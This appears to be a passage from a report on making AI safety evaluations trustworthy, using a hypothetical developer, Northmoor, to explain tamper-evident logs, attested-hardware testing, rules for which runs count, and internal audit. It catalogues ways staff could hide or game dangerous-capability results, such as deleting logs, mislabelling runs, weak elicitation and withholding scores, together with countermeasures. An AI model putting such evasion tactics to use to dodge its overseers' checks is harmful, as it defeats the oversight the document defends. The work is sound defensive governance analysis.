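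Changing the deletion schedule, or moving a file to a folder with a shorter one, should need the same approval. In the guilty version of the biology case, the team leader moved two logs to a folder where a program erased files after 14 days. Under this rule, he would have needed a colleague to approve the move. Even after the program erased the logs, the deletion log would have listed both runs.

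### How a tamper-evident log works

Anyone who administers the register or the deletion log could alter it. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people detect it. Northmoor could build one in four steps:

1. **Hash each entry.** A hash is a short code, like a checksum, that a program calculates from an entry's contents. Changing a score from 61 to 51 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different entry with the same one.
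2. **Chain the entries.** The program includes the previous entry's hash when it calculates the next one. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

   A change to entry 57 therefore changes its hash and every later one.

3. **Build a Merkle tree.** The program hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value, the root, remains. For a log with four entries, the root is:

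$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

4. **Lodge the root with an outsider.** Each night Northmoor sends the new root to an auditor or regulator. Without this step, an administrator could change entry 57, recalculate everything after it and leave no sign of the change.

The tree makes it quick to prove that one entry is in the log. With four entries, Northmoor can prove that the third is there by supplying the entry, the hash before it in the chain and two hashes from the tree, *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The outsider recalculates the root and compares it with the one Northmoor lodged. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2⁷ is 128 and 2⁸ is 256, a log of 200 runs needs about eight:

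$$\lceil \log_2 200 \rceil = 8$$

Northmoor can therefore prove that run 9-2 is in the log without revealing the other 199 entries.

Logging a hash also helps with results that are too dangerous to store in an ordinary register. If Larch explained how to make a pathogen more contagious, the transcript could stay in restricted storage, and the log would need only its hash. Short entries need extra protection. A test of 100 tasks has only 101 possible scores, so someone could hash them all and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

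A tamper-evident log exposes later changes to logged runs, but it can't reveal a run that nobody logged. If staff had left out both biology runs, the proofs for the other 198 would still have worked. The log also can't expose a score that was false when entered, or one that was changed before that night's root was sent to the outsiders. To find unlogged runs, an auditor has to match the register against the computers' job records. A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and lodge a different root with each outsider, so the outsiders should compare the roots they receive.

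### Running tests in attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip signs a hash of the enclave's software with a built-in secret key. In a process called attestation, an outsider can check that signature to learn which software is running before trusting its output.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to tie a score to the model tested. Its enclave loads the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the hashes of all three to the result. The statement goes into a public log. Under this system, Northmoor couldn't have passed off checkpoint 6's score of 14 out of 50 as the release candidate's, because the two checkpoints have different hashes.

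The prototype was expensive because it ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), about 2.2 times the $2.61 for similar processors without an enclave and 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics chip. The paper gives 21.7 instead of 48, but its prices produce that figure only when comparing processors without an enclave to a graphics chip.

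Newer graphics chips have this protection built in, and it slows them much less. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100 chip. The protected mode reduced total output per second by about 15% for one model and 17% for the other. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard software. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the attestation check took about 1.2 seconds in tests.

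*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that running large models entirely inside such hardware is impractical because memory is limited and performance is slow. Asad and Grunseid weaken that objection with results for a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips. But they didn't measure models spread across several machines, and the largest models may need more than one machine.

Google has tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light model well behind the company's newest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, in which the model answered secret questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark inside an enclave. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, graded the answers without ever receiving the model, and Google never saw the questions. In January, Brundage and colleagues had written that such tests had covered only a small language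 model and needed to become much more efficient to work for frontier models.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

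The pilot was designed mainly for secrecy, and the same design could allow suppression. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, and the two sides decide beforehand who receives the result. If Northmoor hosted the enclave and was the only recipient, it could stop a test that was going badly or withhold the score. An outsider should therefore receive a notice when each run starts and the result when it ends. Staff could also run the test on an ordinary machine first and use the enclave only once they expected a good score.

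### Which runs should count?

Researchers try dozens of prompts and settings before a test works properly, and a written plan for every attempt would slow them down. A number that software assigns automatically would not. Northmoor could therefore number and log every run, but require a plan and a threshold only for those that count towards a release. It could draw the boundary as follows:

- A run counts if it uses a registered test on the release candidate, whatever staff call it.
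- All other runs are exploratory. The memo gives their number and the highest score for each type of danger.
- An exploratory run can raise an alarm, but it can't provide reassurance. If one reaches a danger score, staff report it and repeat the test as a run that counts. A low exploratory score never replaces a counted one.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, similarly separates its pilot cases, all treated as diagnostic only, from its formal test. Before the formal test, the researchers fixed the dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping point, and limited how often they could change the system. They kept every failed attempt. Once they had seen the formal dataset, they couldn't tune a later version on it and then present the same data as independent confirmation.

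People could still abuse Northmoor's boundary in several ways:

| Abuse | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Staff preview the biology test under an exploratory label | The test and the checkpoint decide whether a run counts, not the label |
| Staff drop one of the 100 tasks and call the rest a new test | A run counts if it shares more than a fifth of its tasks with a registered test |
| Managers name the release candidate only after seeing its scores | Once they name it, every earlier run of a registered test on that checkpoint counts |
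| Staff stop a run after 20 tasks | Partial runs count, and the memo gives the number of tasks completed |
| Staff use exploratory runs to find settings that give a low score, then register those settings | The memo shows the highest exploratory score beside the counted one |

Even an accurate register of evaluations would probably fail to expose deliberately weak testing in some cases. Staff could test weak elicitation settings on an older checkpoint, never try strong ones on the release candidate, and record every test accurately. Only a reviewer who understands elicitation would notice that they hadn't tried very hard.

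Developers can also select among models. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, then published the top scorer. If the runs were numbered, a reader could at least ask about the other 26 versions.

### Who checks the records

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. If internal auditors at Northmoor had compared the job log with the register every month, they would have found the 12 missing jobs within weeks. They could also have checked who had bypassed the numbering rule and whether a second person had really approved each exclusion.

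Gomez and colleagues distinguish governance audits of this kind from audits of the models themselves. They rate governance audits as cheaper, because established methods need few specialised tools, and less disruptive, because the audits don't directly constrain technical systems. The findings also stay current for longer, since governance structures rarely change. But they also note that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover about three releases after they had happened, so Northmoor's auditors should also check the register before each release.

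Employees may be reluctant to criticise their own company, while outsiders increase the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with an internal chief auditor and outside specialists. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't require them to create an internal audit department.

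The board also needs to know how strong the evidence for each result is. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* sorts evidence into three tiers, from highest to lowest: pre-registered results that passed an audit, repeated runs without an audit, and single runs. The 49% in Northmoor's memo would have been in the lowest tier, and a board member who saw that label might have asked whether anyone had repeated the test.

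*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends reporting a model's capabilities, its behaviour under attack and the developer's openness separately, because a single safety score can hide a weakness in one of them. Under a single score, Northmoor could offset a bad biology result with good marks for documentation.

### What developers have adopted

Google's pilot is a public example of a developer testing its own model in attested hardware, but it doesn't show that Google does this routinely. Under OpenAI's framework, staff set indicative thresholds beforehand, which is one part of pre-registration. Anthropic says it generally stores the traces of its benchmark tests. Both companies have also promised access to embedded evaluators, who could check such records if their agreements cover them.

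No developer appears to have announced that it ties register numbers to computing jobs, logs deletions with a named approver or lodges root values with an outsider. Some may do so privately, or have internal audit departments that they haven't publicised. An auditor can find out by asking for the job log, register entries and deletion log from a randomly chosen week.
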